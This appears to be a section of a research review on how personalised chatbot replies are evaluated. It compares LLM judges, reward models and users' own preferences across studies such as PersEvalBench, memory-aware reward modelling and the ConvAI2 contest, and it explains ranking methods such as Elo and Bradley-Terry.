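*APM* (2026), a study of how well models adapt their style, demonstrates this more directly. The researchers told Qwen3.5 to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user, so the replies could not have been tailored to anyone in particular. A judge that also had no information about the user still raised their average personalisation score by 369%, from about 1.9 to 8.9. A large Qwen model also scored 16% to 30% higher than a very small one, although neither had any information about the user. Such a judge's personalisation scores therefore partly reflect general quality.

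The booking study shows that LLM judges' verdicts also depend on the question they are asked. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues asked them how well the assistant had adapted to the customer's personality and which conversation the customer would prefer. For disagreeable customers, telling the assistant about the trait raised the adaptation score from 1.29 to 3.17 out of 5, but the judges expected the customer to prefer the assistant without this information in 68% of comparisons. Two of the three assistant models had responded to the label by becoming hostile, which counted as adapting but was unlikely to please customers.

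The same study also suggests that absolute scores from a single judge mean little. When assistants had no information about the customer's personality, one judge gave them an average adaptation score of 1.38 and the other gave 3.06. But when that information was available, the two judges agreed closely on which personalities the assistants adapted to most (a correlation of 0.92).

### Recognising replies that misuse what the assistant knows

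PersEvalBench, by Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, tests whether a judge can tell good uses of personal information from bad ones. It contains 403 scenarios, each with a conversation history of about 27 turns, a new request and two replies. One reply uses the history correctly, and the other contains a single deliberate error from one of three categories.

| Family | What the user had said | What the faulty reply does |
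|---|---|---|
| Under-personalisation | Her daughter has a severe peanut allergy | Recommends a gym's nutrition station for the child and ignores the allergy |
| Over-personalisation | They go to see original artists only, never tribute acts | Uses this rule as an argument for choosing a restaurant |
| Misapplied information | They needed an online course, but later said that partly online is fine | Still looks only for online courses |

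Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the histories and replies from detailed plans. Two annotators checked 100 of the faulty replies and confirmed the planned error in 88, and the researchers corrected the other 12. Two different annotators then decided how each piece of personal information should have affected the reply. After resolving their disagreements, they matched the plans in 86.3% of cases. The benchmark's correct answers therefore follow a rule that people mostly accept and don't record which reply anyone liked better.

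The judge reads the history and one reply, and labels the reply as right, under-personalised or over-personalised. For misapplied information, either error label counts as correct, because the reply relies too much on one fact and too little on another. Under this scoring, a program that called every reply over-personalised would recognise 67.7% of all the errors, while no judge with published results recognised more than 66.5%. The program would also reject every good reply, so the share of errors recognised is informative only alongside the share of good replies that a judge wrongly rejects. The table shows both for the 100 scenarios that two people also judged.

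| Judge | Under-personalised | Over-personalised | Misapplied | Good replies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1% |
| Two people, average | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 5.5% |
| Always "over-personalised" | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

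The largest gap between people and models is in identifying under-personalisation, where each person identified 34 of the 36 errors and the best judge with published results identified 23. The judges often detected an error but misclassified it. Across all 403 scenarios, they labelled 26.6% of under-personalised replies as over-personalised. A team that relied on such labels would make its assistant use less personal information when it should use more.

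The hard part for the four judges was deciding what role a fact should play, as it was for GPT-4.1 in the study by Feng and colleagues. Finding the relevant part of the history was less of a problem. When the researchers highlighted the turns that mattered, the judges' error recognition rose by only 1.5 to 4 points.

The two annotators did much worse on over-personalisation, recognising only 62.5% and 50.0% of these errors. Kimi recognised more but also rejected about a quarter of the good replies. The annotators may have found unnecessary references to the user's habits harmless. If so, the benchmark is stricter than the people it is meant to represent, and a judge that follows its rules would reject replies that many readers would accept.

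The judges did much better when they saw the two replies side by side, with an accuracy of 89.0%. When they rated each reply separately from 1 to 5, they scored the good reply higher in only 63.0% of pairs. They gave both replies the same score in 35.9% and scored the faulty reply higher in about 1%, so nearly all their failures were ties. A developer comparing two versions of an assistant can use side-by-side choices, but a system that monitors live conversations has only one reply to check.

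Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues tested five judges, but the tables in the public version of the paper omit Claude Opus 4.6, and a footnote mentions release restrictions. The figure of 63.9% for under-personalisation is therefore from the best of the four published judges, and Claude Opus 4.6 may have scored higher. Those four all have downloadable weights, so the tables provide little evidence about commercial judges. The averages over all five judges, including the 26.6% and the 89.0%, do include the results for Claude Opus 4.6. A Claude judge might also have had an advantage, because a Claude model wrote the replies.

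### Ratings that change with the persona

These judges all assess a reply from the outside, but some researchers ask the model to rate as if it were a particular user. *Studying automatic personalized evaluation for dialog systems*, a poster by Huynh, Diaz and Bigham of Carnegie Mellon University, gave GPT-4o personas that described a mood, such as amusement or boredom. GPT-4o then rated conversations for qualities such as coherence and likeability, with the ratings weighted by their probabilities.

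GPT-4o tended to give lower ratings with a negative persona than with no persona, and similar or higher ratings with a positive one. For nine qualities, including coherence and fluency, its ratings with positive personas were so close to the top of the scale that they left little room for differences between conversations.

Huynh and colleagues looked for ratings that differ between groups of users and also differ from ratings that ignore the group. A judge that represents different users should meet both requirements, but so would a program that took one point off every score whenever the persona was bored. In the amusement persona, GPT-4o is told that it often finds the replies engaging, witty or delightful, so a high rating for engagingness may only repeat the prompt. The poster doesn't compare the ratings with those of real people who were amused or bored by the same conversations, so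 it cannot show whether GPT-4o predicts their ratings.

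## Automatic judges compared with the users themselves

LLM judges and outside annotators can agree about a reply and both be wrong about what the user wanted. Detecting this requires judgments from the users themselves, which researchers rarely collect. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from a major 2025 conference and found that only two included studies with real end users.

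### Predicting a person's choice from a profile

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, ran an early test of whether a language model can judge answers as a particular person would. They gave the model a profile of a real person, asked which of two answers that person would choose, and compared its guess with what the person had said. The table shows how often GPT-4 was right on each of their four datasets, where random guessing would score 50%.

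| Dataset | Contents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 500 Reddit posts with facts about their authors | 94.6% |
| PRISM | Scores for chatbot replies from 1,500 people in 75 countries | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | Answers to 1,498 survey questions | 63.5% |
| Empathetic Conversation | People's written reactions to distressing news articles | 59.1% |

The Reddit result is weak evidence about preferences, because one of the two options usually reflects a fact in the profile. If the profile mentions that someone enjoys the outdoors, a model can easily match it with "I love hiking". On the other three datasets, GPT-4 was wrong in 27% to 41% of cases, and the other three models mostly did worse.

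Dong and colleagues blame what they call persona sparsity, meaning that a profile often contains nothing relevant to the choice at hand. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't reveal what they like to drink. To test this, they cut the profiles down to three facts (education, location and ethnicity) or to religion alone. Their counts give these overall accuracies for GPT-4:

| Profile | OpinionQA | PRISM |
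|---|---|---|
| Full | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Three facts | 61.2% | 70.6% |
| Religion only | 58.8% | 72.7% |

On PRISM, the only one of the four datasets with people's scores for chatbot replies, the full profile made no difference. GPT-4 probably did well there because one reply was often better for almost anyone, as Dong and colleagues also suggest. Its 72.8% is therefore evidence that it can recognise a good reply, but not that it can predict an individual's taste.

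Dong and colleagues also asked each model to rate its certainty from 1 to 100. If scores of about 80 and above count as confident, GPT-4 was right in 90.8% of its 120 confident cases on PRISM and in 70.3% of the rest. On OpinionQA the figures were 80.4% and 60.2%. They recommend relying mainly on the confident cases, but these made up only 12% of PRISM, 16% of OpinionQA and four of the 506 cases in Empathetic Conversation. Confidence also doesn't show that the profile helped, because GPT-4 was still confident in 92 PRISM cases when given only the person's religion, and was right in 88% of them.

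Outside annotators were about as accurate as GPT-4 at guessing users' answers. For 300 of the OpinionQA questions, three crowdworkers read the person's profile and guessed their answer. Their majority vote was right on 63.3% of the questions and GPT-4 was right on 62.3%, a difference of three questions. The paper reports that GPT-4 surpassed people on the cases each was most certain about (79.2% against 71.4%), but there were only 48 such cases for GPT-4 and 42 for the crowdworkers, so chance could easily explain the gap. The crowdworkers were wrong about more than a third of the answers, and a judge that matched them perfectly would make the same mistakes.

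### Answers written with the user's own memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses replies that are much closer than survey answers to what a personalised assistant would write. Each participant ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to compile a profile of their habits and tastes and a list of their recent questions. They could edit the profile, and they added events from the past month, aiming for 30. For each question, the researchers retrieved nine of these memories and picked one of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 at random to write two answers, one with the memories and one without.

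The model wrote the answers with memories under three versions of the instructions. Participants liked these answers less when the instructions pushed the model to use personal context wherever possible. Under the most cautious version, which allowed memories only where they would clearly improve the answer, participants were almost evenly split, preferring the answer with memory in 43.3% of comparisons and the one without it in 40.6%.

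The model that wrote the answers mattered more. The table covers the ordinary instructions, which asked the model to use memories where relevant.

| Model that wrote the answers | Preferred with memory | Preferred without memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |

Memory helped the answers from Claude and GPT, but most participants thought it made Gemini's worse. An average over the three models hides this difference, as would a general claim that people do or don't like personalised answers.

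Individual choices can be hard to explain. One participant had a presentation due the next day and asked when to work on it. The answer with memory put the main block of work at noon, because the profile listed that as the participant's most productive time. The other answer suggested late morning or early afternoon and asked for more details. The participant called this other answer much better and gave no reason. A judge checking whether the assistant had used a relevant memory correctly would probably have picked the answer with memory.

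The study's instructions may have affected some choices. They told participants that the answers differed in their use of memory, then asked them to judge "purely on which response you would prefer to receive as a user". People who know that memory is being tested may pay more attention to it than they would in everyday use.

### What the automatic judges chose

The researchers tested automatic judges on the 291 pairs in which the user had called one answer much better. GPT-5.2, used as an LLM judge, read the question, the memories and both answers, and predicted which answer the user preferred. Skywork-Reward-V2, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, scored each answer separately. The researchers tried several prompts and formats for these judges and reported the best results.

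| Judge | Matches the user's choice | Picks the answer with memory |
|---|---|---|
| The users themselves | – | 45.0% |
| Always "without memory" (majority baseline) | 55.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, answers shown in one order | 58.1% | – |
| GPT-5.2, both orders combined | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with written criteria | 59.6% | – |
| Skywork, shown the memories | 52.9% | 81.1% |
| Skywork, not shown the memories | 58.8% | 19.6% |

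With 291 pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of almost six points, so none of these judges is clearly better than the baseline.

An accuracy of 57.9% also doesn't show which way the errors go. The published figures are enough to work this out. For every 100 pairs, the number in which both the user and GPT-5.2 picked the answer with memory is

both pick memory = (agreement + user's memory picks + judge's memory picks − 100) / 2 = (57.9 + 45.0 + 67.2 − 100) / 2 ≈ 35

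The other cells follow by subtraction:

| Per 100 pairs | Judge picks "with memory" | Judge picks "without memory" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User picks "with memory" | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| User picks "without memory" | 32 | 23 | 55 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

Users preferred the answers without memory by 55 to 45, while GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, preferred the answers with memory by 67 to 33. In 32 of the 42 disagreements, the judge chose the answer with memory and the user did not. A team that relied on this judge would therefore release the version that its users liked less, and collecting more verdicts from the same judge would make the wrong result look more certain.

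The table also shows that users agreed with the judge more often when it picked the answer without memory (70%, 23 of 33) than when it picked the answer with memory (52%, 35 of 67). The second rate is little better than chance. The κ between judge and users is about 0.19.

None of the obvious remedies helped GPT-5.2 much. It picked the same answer whichever came first in 77.7% of pairs, but its accuracy on those pairs was only 60.2%, so position bias was not the main problem. Its stated confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong, averaging 76.6 out of 100 when right and 73.8 when wrong. The written criteria, which told it not to prefer an answer just for being longer or more personal, improved accuracy by 1.5 points, or about four pairs.

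Skywork's results depended heavily on the prompt. It scored the answer with memory higher in 81.1% of pairs when the prompt included the user's memories, but in 19.6% of the same pairs when it didn't. This is probably because a reward model scores how well an answer fits its prompt, so an answer that mentions someone's exercise routine fits better when the prompt mentions it too. That better fit doesn't show whether the user wanted to hear about the routine.

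### A model trained on users' choices

The researchers then trained a judge on the participants' choices. They divided the participants into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until every group had served as the test. The judge therefore always predicted the choices of people it had not learned from. Training had three steps.

The first step was to find what might explain the users' choices. A language model read training examples in batches of ten, each example containing the question, the memories, both answers and the user's choice, and proposed ten criteria from each batch. Five batches gave about fifty proposals. In the round the paper describes, merging duplicates left twelve features. Three concern memory, such as whether an answer assumes more about the user than the question supports. The other nine concern the answers in general, such as their length,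 their number of headings, and whether they commit to a recommendation.

Next, each pair was given a number for each feature. Most of the numbers compare the two answers and are higher when the answer with memory has more of that feature. Some are simple counts, and a language model assigns the rest.

In the last step, a logistic regression learned how much weight to give each feature:

P(user picks the answer with memory) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂))

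Here x₁ to x₁₂ are the features, measured in standard deviations above average, w₁ to w₁₂ are their weights, and b is a constant. The weights are trained to make the users' actual choices as probable as possible, subject to a penalty that grows with the sum of the squared weights. With only a few hundred choices, the penalty keeps the model from relying heavily on patterns that arose by chance.

The resulting model matched 72.8% of the users' choices, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 judging directly. The table lists the five largest weights from a separate fit to all 291 pairs. The last column shows how a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature changes the odds that the user picks the answer with memory.

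| Feature | Weight | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| More headings in the answer with memory | +0.646 | 1.91 |
| Greater length of the answer with memory | +0.571 | 1.77 |
| Retrieved memories are relevant to the question | +0.386 | 1.47 |
| Memories justify the answer's assumptions | +0.323 | 1.38 |
| Answer assumes more than the question supports | −0.201 | 0.82 |

The two strongest features are unrelated to memory. The researchers point out that length and quality are hard to separate, and here length may also be confounded with how each model uses memory. Participants saw the answers side by side, which seems to draw attention to length, as the comparison of BlenderBot with similar chatbots suggested. Some of what the model learned may therefore be specific to side-by-side comparison. The memory features still contributed. Accuracy was 67.0% with only the nine general features and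 62.5% with only the three memory features.

The trained model beats the published 55.0% baseline by 17.8 points, but it beats a simple rule based only on which system wrote the answers by 8.5 points. The published baselines for each system, combined with the overall figure, imply that users picked the answer with memory in 34 of the 45 Claude pairs, 57 of the 110 GPT pairs and 40 of the 136 Gemini pairs. A rule that chose "with memory" for Claude and GPT and "without memory" for Gemini would therefore match 187 of the 291 choices, or 64.3%. Most of the model's lead over this rule comes from the GPT pairs, where the model was right 66.0% of the time and the rule 51.8%. The model scored 75.0% against the rule's 70.6% for Gemini, and 82.2% against 75.6% for Claude, where the difference is only three pairs. The general features may help the model recognise which system wrote the answers, if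 those systems differ in how they use headings and length.

The trained model is more accurate when it is confident, meaning that its predicted probability is far from 50%. It was right on 88.8% of the pairs in its most confident quarter and 83.7% of those in its most confident half, which implies only about 62% accuracy on the other half. A developer could accept the model's confident predictions and ask users about the rest.

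Training on human judgments does not always help this much. In their study of WildChat users, Zhang and colleagues trained small reward models on outside annotators' ratings of personalised replies. The models' scores correlated with such ratings at only about 0.3, similar to the better LLM judges. The researchers conclude that, ideally, the person for whom a reply is personalised should judge it.

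### How the choice of pairs affects these figures

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* screened the answer pairs it showed participants, which limits what its percentages mean. From up to 100 candidate pairs per participant, a language model selected the 15 in which memory had changed the answer most and the memories supported the change. The participants' preferences therefore apply to questions where memory makes a large difference. In most everyday answers the difference would presumably be smaller, and more people would call the two answers about the same. Because the model ranked pairs lower when the memories didn't support the changes, answers with invented personal details are probably underrepresented.

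The second decision was to test the judges only on the 291 pairs with a clear preference, out of 821 usable judgments, because people repeated their weaker preferences less reliably. This gives a cleaner test, but a judge in a working product has to deal with every pair. In another 382 pairs, the user had only a weak preference. If the trained model did no better than chance on these, its accuracy over all 673 pairs with a preference would be about 60%, compared with 72.8% on the clear ones. This assumption is pessimistic, since some weak preferences must be predictable, but it shows how much the result depends on the selection. The 2×2 table has the same limitation, because GPT-5.2 might overrate memory by a different amount in pairs where users hardly cared.

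### Judges that know how a person has rated before

The trained model uses the same weights for everyone, so it can learn that people generally dislike unwarranted assumptions, but not that one user minds them more than another. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried to capture such differences by giving each person's past ratings to an LLM judge.

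Their participants were Chinese speakers, many of them students, who used an AI assistant to plan recipes, gifts, trips and ways to learn a skill. The researchers set the tasks but asked participants to follow their own needs and preferences. After each conversation, participants rated every reply from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied, with no obviously better reply possible). The test covered 6,474 replies to 90 users.

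Before judging a user's conversations about gifts, for example, the judge (Qwen3-8B, a small open model) reads that user's rated conversations about the other three subjects and summarises them in a memory. The memory records the user's average score, how often they gave each score, their special requirements and their preferred format. It also describes what separated the replies they scored 3 from those they scored 4, and 4 from 5. The judge then decides whether a new reply meets this user's standard for a 4 and, if so, for a 5.

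A last step, called calibration, fits the judge's scores to the user's rating scale. The program ranks the judge's scores for all n of the user's replies on that subject, from 0 for the lowest to n − 1 for the highest, and converts each rank into a position in the user's past ratings:

position = (rank + 0.5) / n

Suppose 20% of a user's past ratings are 3s, 30% are 4s and 50% are 5s, and the judge has scored ten new replies. The two lowest have positions 0.05 and 0.15, which are within the bottom 20%, so they receive a 3. The next three receive a 4 and the top five a 5. This corrects a judge that is too generous or too strict, but it assumes that the user will be as satisfied as before. If the assistant had improved and all ten replies deserved a 5, calibration would still give two of them a 3. Developers also cannot use this version on a live conversation, because it needs all the scores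 first.

Wang and colleagues compared this judge with several alternatives:

| Judge | Pearson correlation with users' ratings | F1 for detecting dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers trained on ratings (two versions) | 0.01–0.04 | 0.20–0.23 |
| LLM judges without information about the user (five versions) | 0.13–0.21 | 0.17–0.30 |
| Copying the user's score for a similar past reply | 0.33 | 0.24 |
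| LLM judge with memory and calibration | 0.36 | 0.37 |

F1 combines the share of flagged replies that had dissatisfied the user (a score of 3 or lower) with the share of dissatisfying replies that the judge flagged. Participants gave a 4 or 5 to 84% of replies in the full dataset, so a program that flagged every reply would have an F1 of about 0.27. Only the judge with memory scores clearly above that.

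Copying an old score ignores the quality of the new reply, yet it reached 0.33, not far below the full judge's 0.36. This may be because users have different rating habits. Some give a 5 to almost everything and others rarely do, so a method that captures how strict each user is can predict scores fairly well across a mixed group, even if it can't distinguish one user's good replies from the bad ones.

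Habit alone could explain how well copying a user's old score works. If a third of the variation in scores comes from differences between users' averages, and the copied score contains no information about the new reply, copying would correlate with the real scores at 1/3, which is close to what Wang and colleagues found. Always predicting the user's average would reach √(1/3), or about 0.58, because an average is less noisy than a single old score. That is well above the judge with memory. If copying works for other reasons, the average would do worse than 0.58. The paper mentions baselines that use a user's past average, and defines a measure that removes each user's average before comparing scores, which would settle the question, but its results tables include neither.

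The tables offer some clues from a smaller test with 20 users, in which the judge's correlation with the ratings was 0.14 without a memory and 0.30 with one. The memory includes the user's average and past scores, so some of this gain may also come from knowing the user's scoring habits. Shifting all the scores for a user so that their average matched the user's past average raised the correlation further, to 0.35. This step adds no information about any particular reply, so the last gain comes entirely from habit. Wang and colleagues say that calibration cannot replace memory, but they do not report calibration without memory, which would test this. The quality of the judge's reading also matters, since replacing Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.4 mini, a stronger model, raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.42 when both used memory and rank-based calibration.

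Memories from earlier conversations can also mislead the judge. When one user asked for help with an anniversary gift, the judge criticised the reply for ignoring the user's preferences about travel and language learning. The judge's score of 3 was close to the user's 2, but its explanation was wrong.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a personalised LLM judge could predict an individual's choices. Thirty-two trained annotators read conversations from a public dataset and chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies, or said they had no preference. The researchers showed the judge between one and eight of an annotator's earlier choices and asked it to predict 60 others. In some versions, the examples also included a log of the annotator's clicks or a transcript of the annotator explaining the choice afterwards.

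| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the person's choices | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judge with them, average of 64 versions | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Best recommended version | 58.1% | 55.8% |

With three possible answers, random guessing would score 33%. The recommended version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the person's explanations, and it beat the same model without examples by 9.9 points on harmlessness. But He and colleagues picked it from 64 versions using the same choices they used to measure its accuracy, so it would probably be less accurate on new ones. Click logs often lowered accuracy. Explanations helped most, but they took about five times as long to collect as click logs.

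Predictions were 2.8 to 4.4 points more accurate with a person's own choices as examples than with somebody else's, so the examples did carry information about the individual. However, the average judge did not significantly beat a program that always gave each person's most common answer, scoring 1.9 points lower on harmlessness and 4.2 points higher on helpfulness. He and colleagues also tested it on cases where a person disagreed with the majority of three annotators. It was right in 36% to 37% of them, which they say is impossible using group information. A program that always followed the majority would get none of these cases right, but random guessing would get about a third right.

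The judge found some people much harder to predict than others. On helpfulness, its accuracy was much lower for people who often had no preference (a correlation of −0.89). Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often had no preference on one task also tended to have none on the other (0.73). The judge's accuracy for a person on one task was only weakly correlated with its accuracy for that person on the other (0.18).

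All of these people were outside annotators, as the replies had not been personalised for them. The study therefore shows how much a judge can learn from someone's past choices, but not whether it could tell when a personalised reply suits its user. He and colleagues did not ask anyone to make the same choice twice, so it isn't clear how much better any judge could have done.

### Users of a personalised research assistant

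Balepur and colleagues tested judges on a task in which users had a personal stake. They built MyScholarQA, an assistant that writes long, referenced reports on scientific questions. It infers a profile of the user from papers they select. For each question, it then proposes actions, such as adding a section on metrics, and the user decides which ones it carries out.

The researchers first evaluated the system without real users, as most studies do. They simulated users from published papers and had an LLM judge compare action lists tailored to each user's profile with generic lists. The judge picked the personalised list in 91% to 95% of cases. In a pilot study, however, five real users liked the personalised and generic actions about equally.

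Then 21 computer science researchers, most of whom already used such tools, tried the system in 90-minute interviews. They brought five papers and three questions of their own, and judged each statement in their profile, each proposed action, and how well the report carried out the actions. Of their 1,044 judgments, 73% were positive. The complaints included profile statements that turned something from one paper into a general trait, actions that were too narrow for the question, and reports that were too vague. The earlier automatic metrics had not detected any of the nine most common problems.

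To test whether automatic judges could have predicted the complaints, the researchers matched each item a user disliked with two the same user liked, one chosen at random and the other as similar in style as possible. Always answering "liked" was therefore right 67% of the time. Four LLM judges received the same material as the user, a description of the possible problem, and six examples, and predicted whether the user had liked the item. None beat the 67% baseline by a statistically significant margin. Giving them fewer examples, or simply asking whether the user would be satisfied, did not help.

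This result is less conclusive than it sounds because there were only about 280 complaints, spread over at least nine kinds of problem. For a problem with 30 disliked and 60 liked items, a judge would have to be right on about 68 of the 90 (76%) to beat the baseline significantly, and the researchers set a stricter standard because they ran many tests. The study therefore rules out judges that reliably predict users' complaints, but not judges with a modest ability to do so.

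The findings also apply only partly to dialogue. Balepur and colleagues limit their claims mainly to research reports and their own system, and the participants did not chat with an assistant. The results for the profile are the most relevant, because its statements resemble the memories a conversational assistant stores about its user, and an exaggerated statement could cause problems in either setting. The results for proposed actions concern how an assistant decides to use what it knows. The results for the reports are less relevant, since people read a long literature survey mainly for its coverage and detail. The participants had also corrected their profiles and chosen the actions before they read a report, while someone chatting with an assistant usually sees only the finished reply.

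## Whether metrics and people rank systems in the same order

Developers often don't need to predict each user's opinion. If they have three versions of an assistant, they may only want to know which one people will like best. The metric's average scores then need to put the versions in the right order, which item-level agreement doesn't guarantee.

### How length can reverse a ranking

Suppose people rate replies from three systems, and a metric returns the human rating plus half a point for every 100 words. Each system's replies are all the same length, and their human ratings have a standard deviation of one point.

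| System | Average human rating | Length of replies | Average metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 50 words | 3.85 |
| B | 3.5 | 100 words | 4.00 |
| C | 3.3 | 200 words | 4.30 |

The metric ranks the systems in the reverse of the human order. Yet its item-level correlation with the human ratings is 0.95, because ratings vary much more within each system than between systems. Scoring more replies would not correct the order, since the metric gives every reply from system C the same bonus.

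A metric that ignores length but adds a random error with a standard deviation of three points would have an item-level correlation of only 0.32. With 10,000 replies per system, it would still put all three systems in the right order about 99% of the time, but with 100, it would put A above B only 59% of the time.

Automatic metrics and people don't always rank systems in the same order. In the LAPDOG study, BLEU and ROUGE-L hardly correlated with human ratings of single replies, but they ranked its two systems in the same order as the raters did. GPT-5.2, however, picked a different winner from people when it compared answers with and without memory.

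Length matters so much partly because people disagree about it. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that takes a written criterion, and used it to rank language models on 522 real user queries. Reversing the length criterion nearly reversed the ranking. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was −0.83, so about nine in ten pairs of models changed order. This shows that the reward model follows its instructions, but not that users who like short answers would rank the language models the same way.

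### The ConvAI2 contest

ConvAI2, a 2018 contest for chatbots that keep to an assigned persona, is the classic case of a ranking that changed when people replaced metrics as the judges. According to *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, the organisers first scored 23 teams on unseen PersonaChat-style conversations using perplexity, Hits@1 and word F1. Perplexity measures how improbable the words of the real replies are under the chatbot's model, so lower is better. Hits@1 measures how often the chatbot picks the real next line. A team's place depended on its best rank on any of the three metrics.

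The organisers invited the top seven teams to the human round, and one declined. Crowdworkers then held about 100 short conversations with each of the remaining six chatbots and rated how much they enjoyed each conversation from 1 to 4.

| Team | Place on automatic metrics | Place with people | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1 | 2 | 2.68 |
| ADAPT Centre | 2 | 6 | 1.60 |
| Happy Minions | 3 | 5 | 1.92 |
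| Mohd Shadab Alam | 5 | 4 | 2.33 |
| Lost in Conversation | 6 | 1 | 3.11 |
| Little Baby | 7 | 3 | 2.44 |

Hugging Face won on all three automatic metrics by a wide margin, but Lost in Conversation took the grand prize. The Spearman correlation between the automatic and human rankings is −0.31. The teams in fifth, sixth and seventh place in the automatic ranking are effectively tied, because each had a best rank of third on some metric. If tied teams share a place, the correlation is −0.25. With only six systems, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

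The contest therefore shows that the metrics couldn't rank the finalists correctly, all of which had already done well on them, but not that they rank chatbots backwards. The organisers still found the metrics useful for cutting 23 entries to a number that people could test. This filter was imperfect, since a simple baseline chatbot, which did not compete, scored 2.44 for enjoyment and would have beaten three of the six finalists. Word F1 was the weakest of the filters. As on Topical-Chat, a program that always gave the same few common words beat a trained chatbot, scoring 19.6 against 19.5 for Hugging Face's.

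Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain why the top-ranked system changed. The organisers reread a random sample of conversations with the two leading chatbots without knowing which was which. The crowdworkers had given these conversations average scores of 3.29 for Lost in Conversation and 2.80 for Hugging Face. One organiser gave 2.78 and 2.47, and another 2.71 and 2.00. Both organisers scored the chatbots lower than the crowdworkers did, but all three sets of ratings put Lost in Conversation first.

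Volunteers also chatted with the bots on Messenger and Telegram and rated them, but the organisers discarded all of those ratings because many conversations were senseless or offensive. For example, one person typed little except "Bye" and gave the chatbot 5 out of 5.

The rereaders often complained that Hugging Face's chatbot asked too many questions. It began a reply with a question word 107 times in its 100 conversations, while people did so 12 times. None of the three metrics could detect this, because each scores one reply at a time.

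Expressing the persona clearly didn't guarantee enjoyment either. Workers picked the chatbot's real persona over a random one 98% of the time for Hugging Face, 90% for the winner and 93% for ADAPT Centre, which came last. The organisers often saw chatbots repeat their persona sentences almost word for word, which makes the persona easy to recognise and the conversation dull.

### What people rewarded in these conversations

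The "too many questions" explanation was tentative, and a larger experiment complicates it. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) varied the behaviour of one PersonaChat chatbot in controlled steps. More than 100 crowdworkers talked to each of 28 versions and rated eight qualities. On ConvAI2's automatic metrics, the unmodified chatbot would have placed fourth out of 26.

Stopping the chatbot from repeating itself produced the biggest improvement and raised its ratings on every quality. The researchers did this by changing how the chatbot chose its words, without retraining the model. Perplexity depends only on the model's word probabilities, so it would be the same for the repetitive and improved chatbots, although people found them very different.

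The best version also asked more questions. Its enjoyment score of 3.1 matched that of the ConvAI2 winner, which had about twelve times as much training data. Workers enjoyed the chatbot most when 65.7% of its replies contained a question, compared with 28.8% of the human replies in PersonaChat. Even when nearly every reply contained a question, only 11.9% of workers said that the chatbot asked too many. Hugging Face's questions may therefore have been a problem more because they didn't follow from the conversation than because there were too many. The ConvAI2 organisers had suggested a metric that rewards a human-like balance of questions and answers, but that metric would have penalised the version workers liked best. See and colleagues warn that people may tolerate fewer questions in real life, because the workers were told to get to know their partner.

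The ranking also depended on how people judged. Versions that used rarer, more specific words were not rated clearly more interesting when workers judged one chatbot at a time. When other workers compared two conversations side by side, they found the more specific chatbot more interesting in 56% to 84% of cases. The version with the 84% win rate did not have the highest enjoyment score, so the best system can differ between two reasonable human standards.

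### Turning choices into ratings

When people choose between replies instead of scoring them, researchers commonly use Elo or Bradley-Terry to turn the wins and losses into a ranking of systems.

Elo comes from chess. Every system starts with the same rating, often 1,000, and each vote moves two ratings. Before a vote between systems A and B, the expected result for A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

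new rating of A = old rating of A + K × (S − E)

S is 1 if A wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if A loses, and K limits how far one vote can move a rating. With K = 32 and both systems starting at 1,000, a win for A moves A to 1,016 and B to 984. If B wins the next vote, B moves to 1,001.5 and A to 998.5, so B is ahead because it won last, even though each system has won once.

Bradley-Terry considers all the votes together, so their order is irrelevant. It gives each system a strength β and assumes that

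P(A beats B) = β_A / (β_A + β_B)

A program searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If A and B are the only systems and A has won three of their four votes, A's strength is three times B's. That is a lead of 191 points on the usual scale, where a ratio of ten equals 400 points. With few votes, a system may win every vote it is in. Raising its strength then always makes the votes more probable, so its best-fitting strength is infinite.

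Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes. As *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) describes it, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Visitors judge answers to their own prompts, but the site doesn't adapt the models to each visitor. The votes can therefore show whether people's tastes in models differ, but not whether a personalised assistant serves its user well.

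### Whether each user has a different ranking

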